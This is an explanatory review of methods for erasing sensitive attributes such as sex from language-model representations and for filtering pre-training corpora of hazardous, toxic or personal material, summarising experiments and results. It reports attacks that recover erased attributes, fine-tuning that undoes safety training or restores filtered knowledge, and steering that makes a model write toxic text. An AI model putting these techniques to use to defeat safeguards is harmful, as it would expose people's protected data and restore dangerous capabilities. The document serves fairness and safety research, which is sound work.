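An employer that prompts a language model can edit the vectors that pass between the model's layers if it runs the model itself, though there is no single vector to edit before the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), which studies models that judge job candidates, describes taking the difference between a model's average internal vectors for two groups, then setting every vector's component along that direction to a fixed value.

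Editing one layer may not be enough, because the next layer is nonlinear and can turn any remaining nonlinear traces of the attribute into linear ones. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers one layer at a time, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. They fit an eraser to the first layer's vectors, apply it, run the edited vectors through to the next layer, and repeat the process there.

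They tested this by erasing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The table shows each model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte. Predicting text only from how common each word piece is would give an error of 2.90 for LLaMA and 2.66 for Pythia.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
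| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

SAL deletes the same kind of information as LEACE but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. It did much more damage, which suggests that keeping each edit small matters when a developer makes dozens in a row. Language models need grammar for almost every word, so erasing information about sex might do much less harm than erasing information about grammar. The experiment didn't test that, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests that use narrower concepts and also examine how the model behaves.

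### What an organisation needs

An organisation needs a sample of vectors with attribute labels to fit any of these erasers. Fitting TC-LEACE also requires task labels for the same people. Applying a fitted eraser requires neither kind of label and takes very little computation.

The fitting sample has to be large and resemble the people the system will judge. He and colleagues show that the leftover squared difference between group means is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. In their celebrity photographs, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as LEACE guarantees, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new people. An audit should therefore use people who weren't in the fitting sample.

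An eraser fitted to one encoder's vectors is not guaranteed to work on another's, so the organisation must refit the eraser if it fine-tunes the encoder or if the supplier releases an update. It must also refit the eraser if the applicants change, for example because the employer starts recruiting in another country. LEACE is easy to refit because it needs only means and covariances, which a program can update as new vectors arrive, but collecting new attribute labels is harder.

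Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues recommend using only linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network, on vectors from which a linear eraser has removed the attribute.

### Erasing an attribute does not make a model forget a record

Erasers that work on finished vectors leave the encoder's parameters unchanged, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Anyone who has the encoder can run it without the eraser and get the original vectors. Private information that the encoder memorised also stays in its parameters. For example, if the encoder memorised an applicant's phone number from an old CV in its training corpus, erasing sex from its output does not remove the number.

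Someone who sees vectors only after a sensitive attribute has been erased from them may still be able to tell whether a person's CV was in the training data. LEACE removes one direction for a two-valued attribute, so a 768-dimensional vector keeps the other 767. A membership inference attack that compares the vectors of several altered copies of the CV would probably work almost as well as it did before the erasure.

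Gender has been erased from a model's representations if a probe can't distinguish women's vectors from men's, but that is no evidence that the model behaves as though it had never trained on a particular woman's CV. If an employer used LEACE, an erasure method, to comply with a request to delete someone's CV from a model, the model itself would be unchanged and would still have the CV memorised.

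## Does removal withstand stronger tests, and what does it cost?

Linear erasure can leave an attribute completely readable. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, they are independent of each other, and the attribute a is their product:

| x₁ | x₂ | a |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both groups have an average vector of (0, 0), so the covariance between the vectors and the attribute is zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and logistic regression learns weights of zero. But the product of the two numbers identifies the attribute every time. A neural network can also identify it with two hidden units that together compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 in one group and 0 in the other.

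Real résumés could contain patterns like this. In a country that conscripts men, a year's gap at age 19 suggests the applicant is a man, while one at 32 may suggest a woman. The gap and the age together reveal more about the applicant's sex than either does alone.

To stop such probes, an eraser must achieve nonlinear guardedness, meaning that no predictor of any kind can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This requires the edited vectors to be statistically independent of the attribute, so that every group has the same distribution of vectors. Linear guardedness requires only that the groups have the same average vector.

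### Training against an adversary

Early attempts at nonlinear removal changed how the encoder was trained. In adversarial censoring, a second classifier, the discriminator D, learns to predict the sensitive attribute s from the representation z during training. The encoder E and the task classifier C learn to predict the task label y while making D fail:

min over E and C, max over D, of average[γ log D(s | z) − log C(y | z)]

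The setting γ controls how much D's failure counts.

Song and Shmatikov tested this on classifiers trained with labels. They call it "overlearning" when a model learns attributes that it wasn't trained to predict and that have little to do with its task. For example, the gender classifier's features revealed race, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the photographs. The researchers censored several such models, then trained a new network to predict the hidden attribute from the censored vectors.

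They also devised an attack called de-censoring. The attacker trains an ordinary network to predict the attribute from labelled examples. A second network learns to turn each censored vector into the features that the first network computes for the same input, and the attacker predicts the attribute from the result. The last four columns show how often an attacker identified the attribute:

| Task / hidden attribute | Task accuracy, before / after censoring | Guessing | No censoring | Censored | De-censored |
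|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender / race | 90% / 90% | 43% | 62% | 53% | 59% |
| Gender / identity | 99% / 98% | 1% | 34% | 30% | 40% |
| Indoor or outdoor / type of scene | 91% / 91% | 1% | 31% | 13% | 20% |
| Age of a tweet's author / identity | 76% / 58% | 7% | 38% | 34% | 37% |

De-censoring can't add information about race, because its only input during the attack is the censored vector. That vector must already have contained the information, in a form that was harder to learn. The 53% therefore partly reflected the weakness of the first attack. For identity, the de-censoring attack did even better than the ordinary attack on uncensored vectors, so 34% was also an underestimate.

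Raising γ didn't help. On the faces labelled by race, it made the attacker *more* accurate, perhaps because the discriminator came to dominate training.

Adversarial training also can't censor an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, the features still revealed race, but a discriminator could not have learned to detect race from those faces. Censoring the last layer also leaves earlier layers unprotected, so someone who has the whole model can train a new classifier to predict the attribute from an earlier layer.

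Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks, since the simple visual features that reveal gender also help to reveal race and identity. However, a different kind of censoring in their experiments, which also penalises z for retaining information about the input in general, cut the attacker's accuracy on scene type to 2%, or 3% after de-censoring. The model's accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes fell by less than two points. The networks were small and the face photographs only 50 pixels wide, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the lesson about weak attacks still applies.

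### A formula in place of the adversary

Several newer methods replace the discriminator with a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let K be a table of the similarities between every pair of people's vectors, usually

k(zᵢ, zⱼ) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and let L be a similar table for their attributes. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

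where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With this choice of k and a suitable choice for the attribute, the true value for the whole population is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent.

If there are two groups of equal size, and L is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity between them. The within-group average includes each person's similarity to themselves.

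In the opening example, let q be the similarity of two vectors that differ in one number. Vectors that differ in both have a similarity of q². The average is (1 + q²)/2 within a group and q between groups, so

HSIC = ¼ × [(1 + q²)/2 − q] = (1 − q)²/8

This is above zero whenever q is below 1, so HSIC detects the dependence that the covariance does not. If k is the dot product of two vectors, HSIC is zero, like the covariance.

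### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues use HSIC in a method called Obliviator, which edits finished vectors and leaves the original encoder alone. It repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network on the vectors. The loss rewards a low HSIC between the network's output and the sensitive attribute, and a high HSIC between its output and both the original vectors and the network's own input. If task labels are available, a supervised version also rewards a high HSIC with those.
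2. Find functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute but vary as closely as possible with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to preserve. When the researchers trained a single network without this step, accuracy at predicting gender and occupation fell for a while, then levelled off before erasure was complete. With the full method, nonlinear probes were about as accurate as always guessing the most common group. With the best earlier methods, probe accuracy stayed 8 to 14 points above that level.

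### The conditional autoencoder

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues published a simpler method that keeps more useful information. An encoder e turns the original vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute c:

loss = average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the attribute c separately, so z needs to contain only the information that can't be inferred from c. After training, the employer uses z and can discard the decoder.

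The opening example has an exact solution of this kind. If z is x₁, which on its own contains no information about a, the decoder can multiply x₁ by a to recover x₂ and rebuild the vector perfectly.

Simai and colleagues compared the method with Obliviator on the Bias in Bios biographies, where always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time. The table shows how well classifiers predicted occupation from the edited vectors when nonlinear probes had roughly the same accuracy on gender:

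| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without occupation labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder was trained without occupation labels, so the same codes could be used for other tasks. Without erasure, occupation accuracy was about 80.5% for BERT and 85% for DeepSeek, and hiding gender lowered it by 6 to 9 points. Llama lost less accuracy, but its gender information was not fully hidden, because the probe still predicted gender nine points better than guessing.

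The results are from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse, but an 18-point lead over the version of Obliviator that had the same information is probably too large to be luck. The two papers' measures of preserved information may also capture different things. Obliviator rewards a high HSIC with the original vectors, but HSIC depends on the chosen similarity function, and shrinking a code towards zero can lower its HSIC without destroying any information. Reconstruction tests more directly whether the information survived.

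### Two other approaches

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for an orthogonal projection that gives the groups matching distributions. They measure the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within groups to similarities between them. For a two-valued attribute, this measure is proportional to HSIC. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A projection that deletes x₂ would solve the opening example, but the method assumes that some set of directions contains all the information about the attribute. If a real encoder mixes that information with everything else, the projection has to delete a lot of other information too. In the comparison by Simai and colleagues, this method either lost more occupation accuracy or revealed more about gender than theirs did.

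In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to avoid damage by keeping edited vectors close to ones that real inputs produce. They train a nonlinear probe and find the direction in which a small change to a person's vector would most affect the probe's prediction. They then move the vector a small step along only the part of that direction in which similar people's vectors also vary. They repeat this process, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The best version first applies LEACE and another quick linear edit.

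The researchers erased gender from 13 language models' representations of the biographies. When they allowed occupation accuracy to fall by up to five points, the best version of their method brought a new probe's accuracy at predicting gender to within half a point of guessing on 12 models, while Obliviator did so on none. With a one-point limit, their method reached that level on three models and Obliviator still on none. When they let the edits move representations in any direction, probes in their text tests still scored 6 to 10 points above guessing on average.

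These counts are probably optimistic. Avitan and colleagues chose the best stopping point for each method using the same test data they report results on. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy within half a percentage point of guessing can also be partly luck. The paper gives two counts of the tests in which Obliviator stayed within the smallest accuracy limit, 13 of 39 and all 39, so its average scores for Obliviator are hard to interpret.

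### What complete removal has to cost

Better methods can't avoid every loss. The guarantee that Simai and colleagues prove assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. They simulated violations of this assumption using three hidden quantities, one of which they made increasingly correlated with the attribute. A probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The code preserved the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly but gradually lost the correlated one. Violating the assumption therefore made the code less useful but didn't expose the attribute, at least in this simulation with 16-number vectors.

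For a yes-or-no decision, we can calculate a minimum cost. Suppose an employer's records count 70% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants as qualified. If z is independent of sex, a classifier that uses only z must shortlist both sexes at the same rate, s. Say it shortlists half of each. Then it rejects at least 20 qualified men in every 100 men and shortlists at least 20 unqualified women in every 100 women. If it shortlists 70% of each, it can be right about every man, but it will be wrong about at least 40 women in 100. A group's error rate can't be less than the gap between its shortlisting rate and its share of qualified people, so the two error rates add up to at least

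|s − 0.7| + |s − 0.3| ≥ 0.4

No encoder or eraser can improve on this minimum, which an employer can work out from its own records before trying any of these methods. If past recruiters underrated women, though, some of the decisions that contradict the records will correct their mistakes.

Information theory gives a more general limit. Let H(X) be the average number of bits needed to specify a vector, H(X | A) the number needed by someone who already knows the attribute, and I(Z; X) the number of bits about the original vector that the edited one retains. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, an eraser that removes the attribute completely can retain at most

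I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

An eraser that retains more must reveal something. If ε(u) is the smallest possible leak, in bits, for an eraser that retains at least u bits, then

max{0, u − H(X | A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

These results assume that the number of possible vectors is finite and that no vector occurs in more than one group.

The vectors in the opening example contain two bits, one of which is the attribute. An eraser that keeps x₁ and deletes x₂ retains one bit, the most that complete removal allows. To retain 1.5 bits, an eraser must leak at least half a bit, for example by also keeping x₂ for a random half of people. The upper limit is 0.75 bits, the leak from a cruder method that publishes the whole vector for a random 75% of people and nothing for the rest.

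Sex, recorded as one of two values, carries at most one bit of information, while a 768-number vector can hold thousands, so erasing sex should remove very little. But the task may need that bit, as in the hiring example, and it isn't always possible to remove so little. It's also unclear how much of the 6-to-9-point loss on the biographies is unavoidable and how much comes from imperfect methods. Akbari and colleagues suspect that much of the trade-off comes from how a particular encoder mixes attributes together, because Obliviator lost less occupation accuracy with DeepSeek than with BERT. The autoencoder doesn't clearly follow that pattern. Its accuracy after erasure was higher with DeepSeek, but it also started higher, and the loss was slightly larger.

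Removal reduces accuracy more when the sample is skewed, as it did for INLP in the earlier test on tweets. When Akbari and colleagues ran a similar test with Obliviator, accuracy at classifying tweets as happy or sad fell from 75.4% to 74.5% if the dialects, a stand-in for race, were equally common in both groups. If one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%, not much better than chance. An employer whose past hires were mostly men faces the same problem, because sex will look more closely tied to suitability in the fitting data than it really is.

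### Why a failed probe is not proof

Probes can miss information that is still present because they are hard to train. While developing Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers to erase gender in one stage. Neural-network probes then did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, still identified gender correctly about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions, the neural networks matched that accuracy. The researchers now report the highest accuracy from ten attempts with two kinds of probe.

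Tougher tests of the conditional autoencoder have found traces of the attribute. On one set of tweets with equal numbers from each dialect group, a neural-network probe identified the group correctly 52.9% of the time, but a method that simply looks up the most similar vectors reached 57.3%. A classifier that copied those predictions would select the two groups at rates almost 15 points apart, which would matter in hiring even though the accuracy looks close to chance.

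Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a probe. They calculated HSIC on held-out tweets and checked whether the value was unusually high compared with those from 500 random shuffles of the dialect labels. If the codes were independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would wrongly indicate dependence.

| Tweets per test | Original BERT vectors, two datasets | Autoencoder, two datasets |
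|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 20 of 20 tests detect dependence | 0 and 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 and 20 | 4 and 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 and 20 | 13 and 10 |

The autoencoder greatly weakened the dependence but did not eliminate it. A company with a hundred thousand labelled examples could probably detect what remains, even though an auditor with a thousand tweets would have found nothing. Anyone reporting that a test found no dependence should therefore state the sample size and the kinds of probe used.

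An edit removes no information if a known formula can reverse it, because anyone can then recover the original vector and run an ordinary probe on it. Simai and colleagues show this with an edit that matches the averages and covariances of a language model's internal vectors for toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes identified toxic prompts 71% of the time after the edit, 85% after the researchers reversed it, and 87% on the untouched vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger make a similar objection to earlier nonlinear erasers, which use functions that are reversible or nearly so. A projection can't be reversed because it deletes dimensions.

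Another result raises doubts about Simai and colleagues' probes. They used their decoder to rebuild every BERT vector from z with the attribute set to "man", and a new classifier still predicted occupation with 80% accuracy. The rebuilt vector is a function of z and a constant, so it can't contain more information about occupation than z does, yet classifiers reached only about 74% on z. Perhaps the researchers trained the model used for this rebuilding with a weaker penalty. If not, the classifiers miss some of the occupation information in z, and they could be missing gender information too.

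### Do the decisions become fairer?

Complete erasure would guarantee demographic parity but not equal true-positive rates. In practice, nonlinear erasure has also narrowed the gap in those rates. Akbari and colleagues report that, on the biographies, Obliviator reduced the typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates from 15.7 points to 4.6 with BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 with DeepSeek. LEACE removed only about a fifth of a comparable gap after the classifier was retrained, though the tests differed in other ways.

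A less accurate classifier can also have smaller gaps simply because it gives everyone worse answers. The tweets with the 80–20 split show the two effects separately, as Obliviator removed more and more of the information about race:

| Race probe's accuracy | Mood accuracy | Gap in rate of "happy" predictions | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 38 points | 38 points |
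| 75% | 70.4% | 23 points | 24 points |
| 65% | 64.1% | 2 points | 9 points |
| 55% | 57.8% | 7 points | 9 points |

Most of the improvement came while the probe was still well above chance. Lowering the probe's accuracy from 65% to 55% reduced task accuracy by another six points, left the gap in true-positive rates unchanged and slightly widened the gap in "happy" predictions.

An employer that only wants fairer shortlists may do better to measure the decisions at each stage of removal and stop early. If it intends to send the vectors to another company, stopping early would leave sex or race easy to infer from them, so the extra loss of accuracy from continuing may be worth accepting.

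## Is it better to remove the material from the corpus?

A developer who filters the corpus before pre-training can produce an encoder that never learned the unwanted material, which no eraser can do. Filtering also affects every system built on the encoder, so customers don't each have to collect labels and fit an eraser. However, only the developer can filter the corpus, and must choose what to remove before seeing how the model behaves.

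Most of the evidence comes from language models that generate text. Encoders learn from similar corpora in a similar way, but few of these experiments examined the models' representations directly.

### Ways to change a corpus

Imagine a web page with a news report about nurses, a racist comment below it, and one nurse's phone number. A developer can drop the whole page, which also loses the report. Or the developer can keep the page and change how much each token counts in training:

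loss = −Σ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | earlier tokens)

Here xⱼ is a token and wⱼ is its weight, normally 1. A weight between 0 and 1 makes the token count for less, a weight of 0 masks it, and a negative weight trains the model *not* to predict it. A masked token still serves as context for later ones, unless the developer replaces it with a placeholder.

Another option is to have a language model rewrite the comment. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) did this with 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously offensive 4chan board. An automated scorer rated the rewritten messages less toxic than conversations the same model generated from scratch. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) generates several rewrites and prefers the one closest in meaning to the original.

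To reduce stereotypes, the developer can use counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the group terms swapped, so that "The nurse said she was late" also appears as "The nurse said he was late".

### Removing technical knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering can stop a model from learning hazardous technical knowledge. The researchers used harmless specialist biology, related to the dangerous kind, as a stand-in. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Another language model drew up a blocklist of technical terms from scientific papers. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A less strict filter sent the flagged documents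 in the final stage to a classifier, which approved about half of them.

| Filter | Specialist questions, multiple choice | Specialist questions, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about 25% on the specialist questions, no better than guessing, when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did better on multiple choice, possibly by spotting clues in the options, since always picking the longest answer is right 46% of the time on the full benchmark. The unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either, so the experiment could show only a limited drop.

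The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but didn't affect the filtered models. Filtering didn't help when the prompt included a passage with the answer, because the models could read the answer there. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage like this in the prompt.

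Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared dropping whole documents with filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology knowledge less. When they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they dropped documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

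Filtering can have a large effect on pre-training and still leave the knowledge easy to restore. *DETER* (2026), which also filters out medical text, reports that its largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Training the model against the removed text as well raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still 0.01% of the pre-training total. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, partly because the tests differ. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical text, which may require little more than picking up the vocabulary and style, whereas answering specialist questions requires facts.

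### Finding the examples responsible

A classifier selects text by its content, which may not show how much the text affects the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a safety classifier correctly marked every training example as harmful, so its labels couldn't show which examples mattered most. Influence functions estimate this directly. For a training example x and an output q, the influence is

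I(x, q) = −∇log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where L(x) is the loss on the example, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around their current values. A high score means that giving x more weight in training would make q more likely. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first used these scores to decide what to delete. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, removed the examples with the most influence on toxic outputs, and retrained it. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

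They had much more success with a different approach. They scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless outputs, and selected 2% of all tokens. During training they gave these tokens a weight of −1. The table shows results for a model with a billion parameters, which completed each prompt 25 times:

| Treatment | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Perplexity |
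|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 |
| Dropping documents that contain banned words | 45% | 18.5 |
| Dropping documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 36% | 18.6 |
| Training on human preferences afterwards | 43% | 19.1 |
| Negative weight on influential tokens | 7% | 22.2 |

The classifier had an advantage because the researchers also used it to score the completions, yet the negative weights still did far better. The negative weights made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but this effect was much smaller when the researchers applied the same penalty while fine-tuning existing models. Toxicity then fell by a factor of three to five and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, so a developer may not need to train a new model from scratch.

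Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one graphics processor, with a small model in place of the large one. At that rate, a corpus of 550 billion tokens would take about 4,100 hours.

Coalson and colleagues write that their models lack the toxic directions found in other models. When they read out word predictions from the intermediate layers, toxic words never had an average probability above 0.4%. But when they subtracted the vectors for non-toxic prompts from those for toxic prompts, they found a direction that suppresses toxicity. Pushing the model in the opposite direction made it produce toxic text for every prompt. The model had therefore learned to distinguish toxic prompts from others, and it could still write toxic text. It learned this from toxic text, because a negative weight on a toxic token has an effect only if the token stays in the corpus.

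### When removing everything unsafe backfires

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages that they had scored for harm from 0 to 5. After safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and tested them again. From the third row of the table on, each row adds something to the row above it.

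| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| Plus texts explaining why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers inserted in unsafe text | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did slightly worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. The later improvements come from adding new material, including 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, as well as from removing material. The last figure also relies on a generation method that discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning marker.

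Rewriting can lose facts. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The excerpt in the paper mentions neither the place nor the year.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same materials and model size but varied when the safety interventions began. Training ran for 600 billion tokens. Three models received the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and the two later starters saw only safe pages until then. A fourth model saw only safe pages throughout. With ordinary text generation, the fourth model was the least safe before any safety training, and the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best.

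With the method that avoids warning markers, starting at the beginning of training worked best. Starting then also made safe and harmful text easiest for a linear probe to separate in the model's last layer, especially when the data included markers. Models that start earlier see more of the new material, but increasing the amount didn't consistently make them safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results.

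The model trained only on safe pages also answered fewer trivia questions correctly (6.0%) than the model that had the rewritten pages from the start (12.7%). The discarded pages may have contained useful facts, and the rewritten text may also have been easier to learn from.

### The case for keeping some toxic data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model may be easier to detoxify if it has seen more toxic text. Their explanation relies on superposition, or the overlap between features' directions. They suggest that features that are rare in the corpus overlap especially heavily with others. They measure this overlap as entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between a feature's direction and any other feature's.

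Suppose a developer reduces toxicity by subtracting 5 units along the toxicity direction from the model's internal vectors. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the toxicity direction, that feature's reading falls by 4 units, but if the cosine is 0.2, it falls by only 1. The developer can therefore subtract more before damaging the rest of the model when the feature being reduced overlaps less with others.

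The researchers first tested this on tiny models that had to represent 12 artificial sequences in four dimensions. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, the entanglement would be 0.43. As they added training examples of rare sequences, the entanglement of those sequences fell towards that of the common ones.

They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from the cleaned corpus C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. To detoxify a model, they used a method called steering, which moved its internal vectors away from the toxicity direction as it generated text. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and loss on ordinary web text.

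| Steering | Clean data, toxicity / loss | 10% from 4chan, toxicity / loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. Strong steering roughly halved the probability given to the correct next token. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the clean one.

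Toxic pre-training data helped other detoxification methods less consistently. After training on another AI model's preferences between answers, toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one pre-trained with 10% toxic data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, it was 39.3 and 37.6, respectively.

The evidence about representations is also weaker than the evidence from steering. Linear probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model with 25% toxic data, but only by about one percentage point on average across the model's components. Li and colleagues measured entanglement itself only in the tiny models. Anyone who downloads the larger model can run it without steering, and would then have the more toxic version.

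### Do knowledge and attitudes need different treatment?

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. Technical knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily acquire it. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require that kind of knowledge, and a model may need examples of this behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it.

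An experiment by Rathi and Radford supports the first half of this. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, which might have been hard for a model that knew no medicine. The model trained with placeholders refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

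*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) gives some evidence that toxicity is hard to remove after training. It reports poor results from using a method designed for removing knowledge to remove toxicity from a finished model, and attributes them to toxicity being spread across the model's layers.

Filtering toxic text can make a model less toxic by default. In Coalson and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the share of prompts with toxic completions from 59% to 36%, and Li and colleagues' clean model was the less toxic one before steering. But filtering may also make the model harder for a developer to control afterwards. None of these researchers filtered both knowledge and toxicity from the same model and ran the same tests, so it's plausible but unproven that filtering the two has different effects. O'Brien and colleagues did run their attacks on Maini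 and colleagues' models, and the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones.

For an encoder, the answer also depends on its use. One that helps to moderate comments must represent toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that models detected toxicity better as the share of toxic data rose. A résumé encoder doesn't need to represent toxicity and can't write insults. The main danger is that its directions for toxicity and for a minority group overlap. More toxic data might separate them, but much of the abuse on 4chan is aimed at minorities, so it might instead increase the overlap. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

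### Social bias has no single source

A developer can't remove the association between "nurse" and "she" by deleting a single document, because it comes from a huge number of harmless sentences. In the invented corpus used earlier, "nurse" appeared with "she" 80 times and with "he" 20 times. Balancing the pronouns by deletion means discarding 60 of the 100 sentences about nurses. Counterfactual augmentation keeps all 100 and adds a copy of each with the pronoun swapped, so each pronoun appears 100 times. The difference between the two PMI scores falls from log 4 to zero.

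The swap does the same for any word that isn't on the list of group terms, including "ballet", but it doesn't change how often "ballet" appears near "nurse". The two words can therefore stay close together, as stereotypically female words did after Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the gender direction.

The results may not carry over between languages either. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites earlier research in which augmentation significantly reduced bias in English models, and another study in which fine-tuning a multilingual model on English data increased its bias in French and German.

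Some documents contribute more to social bias than others. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly lowered their performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences barely reduced bias, possibly because the large model introduced its own biases. By contrast, Maini and colleagues found that for harmful requests, rewriting helped and dropping didn't.

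### Personal data

Filtering works better for personal data, because the developer can often identify the text it comes from. A model can't memorise an applicant's phone number if the number never appears in its training data. The developer can replace the number with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page, which wastes less text than removing the whole document. A placeholder is also safer than masking the number from the loss, because masking leaves the number in the model's context.

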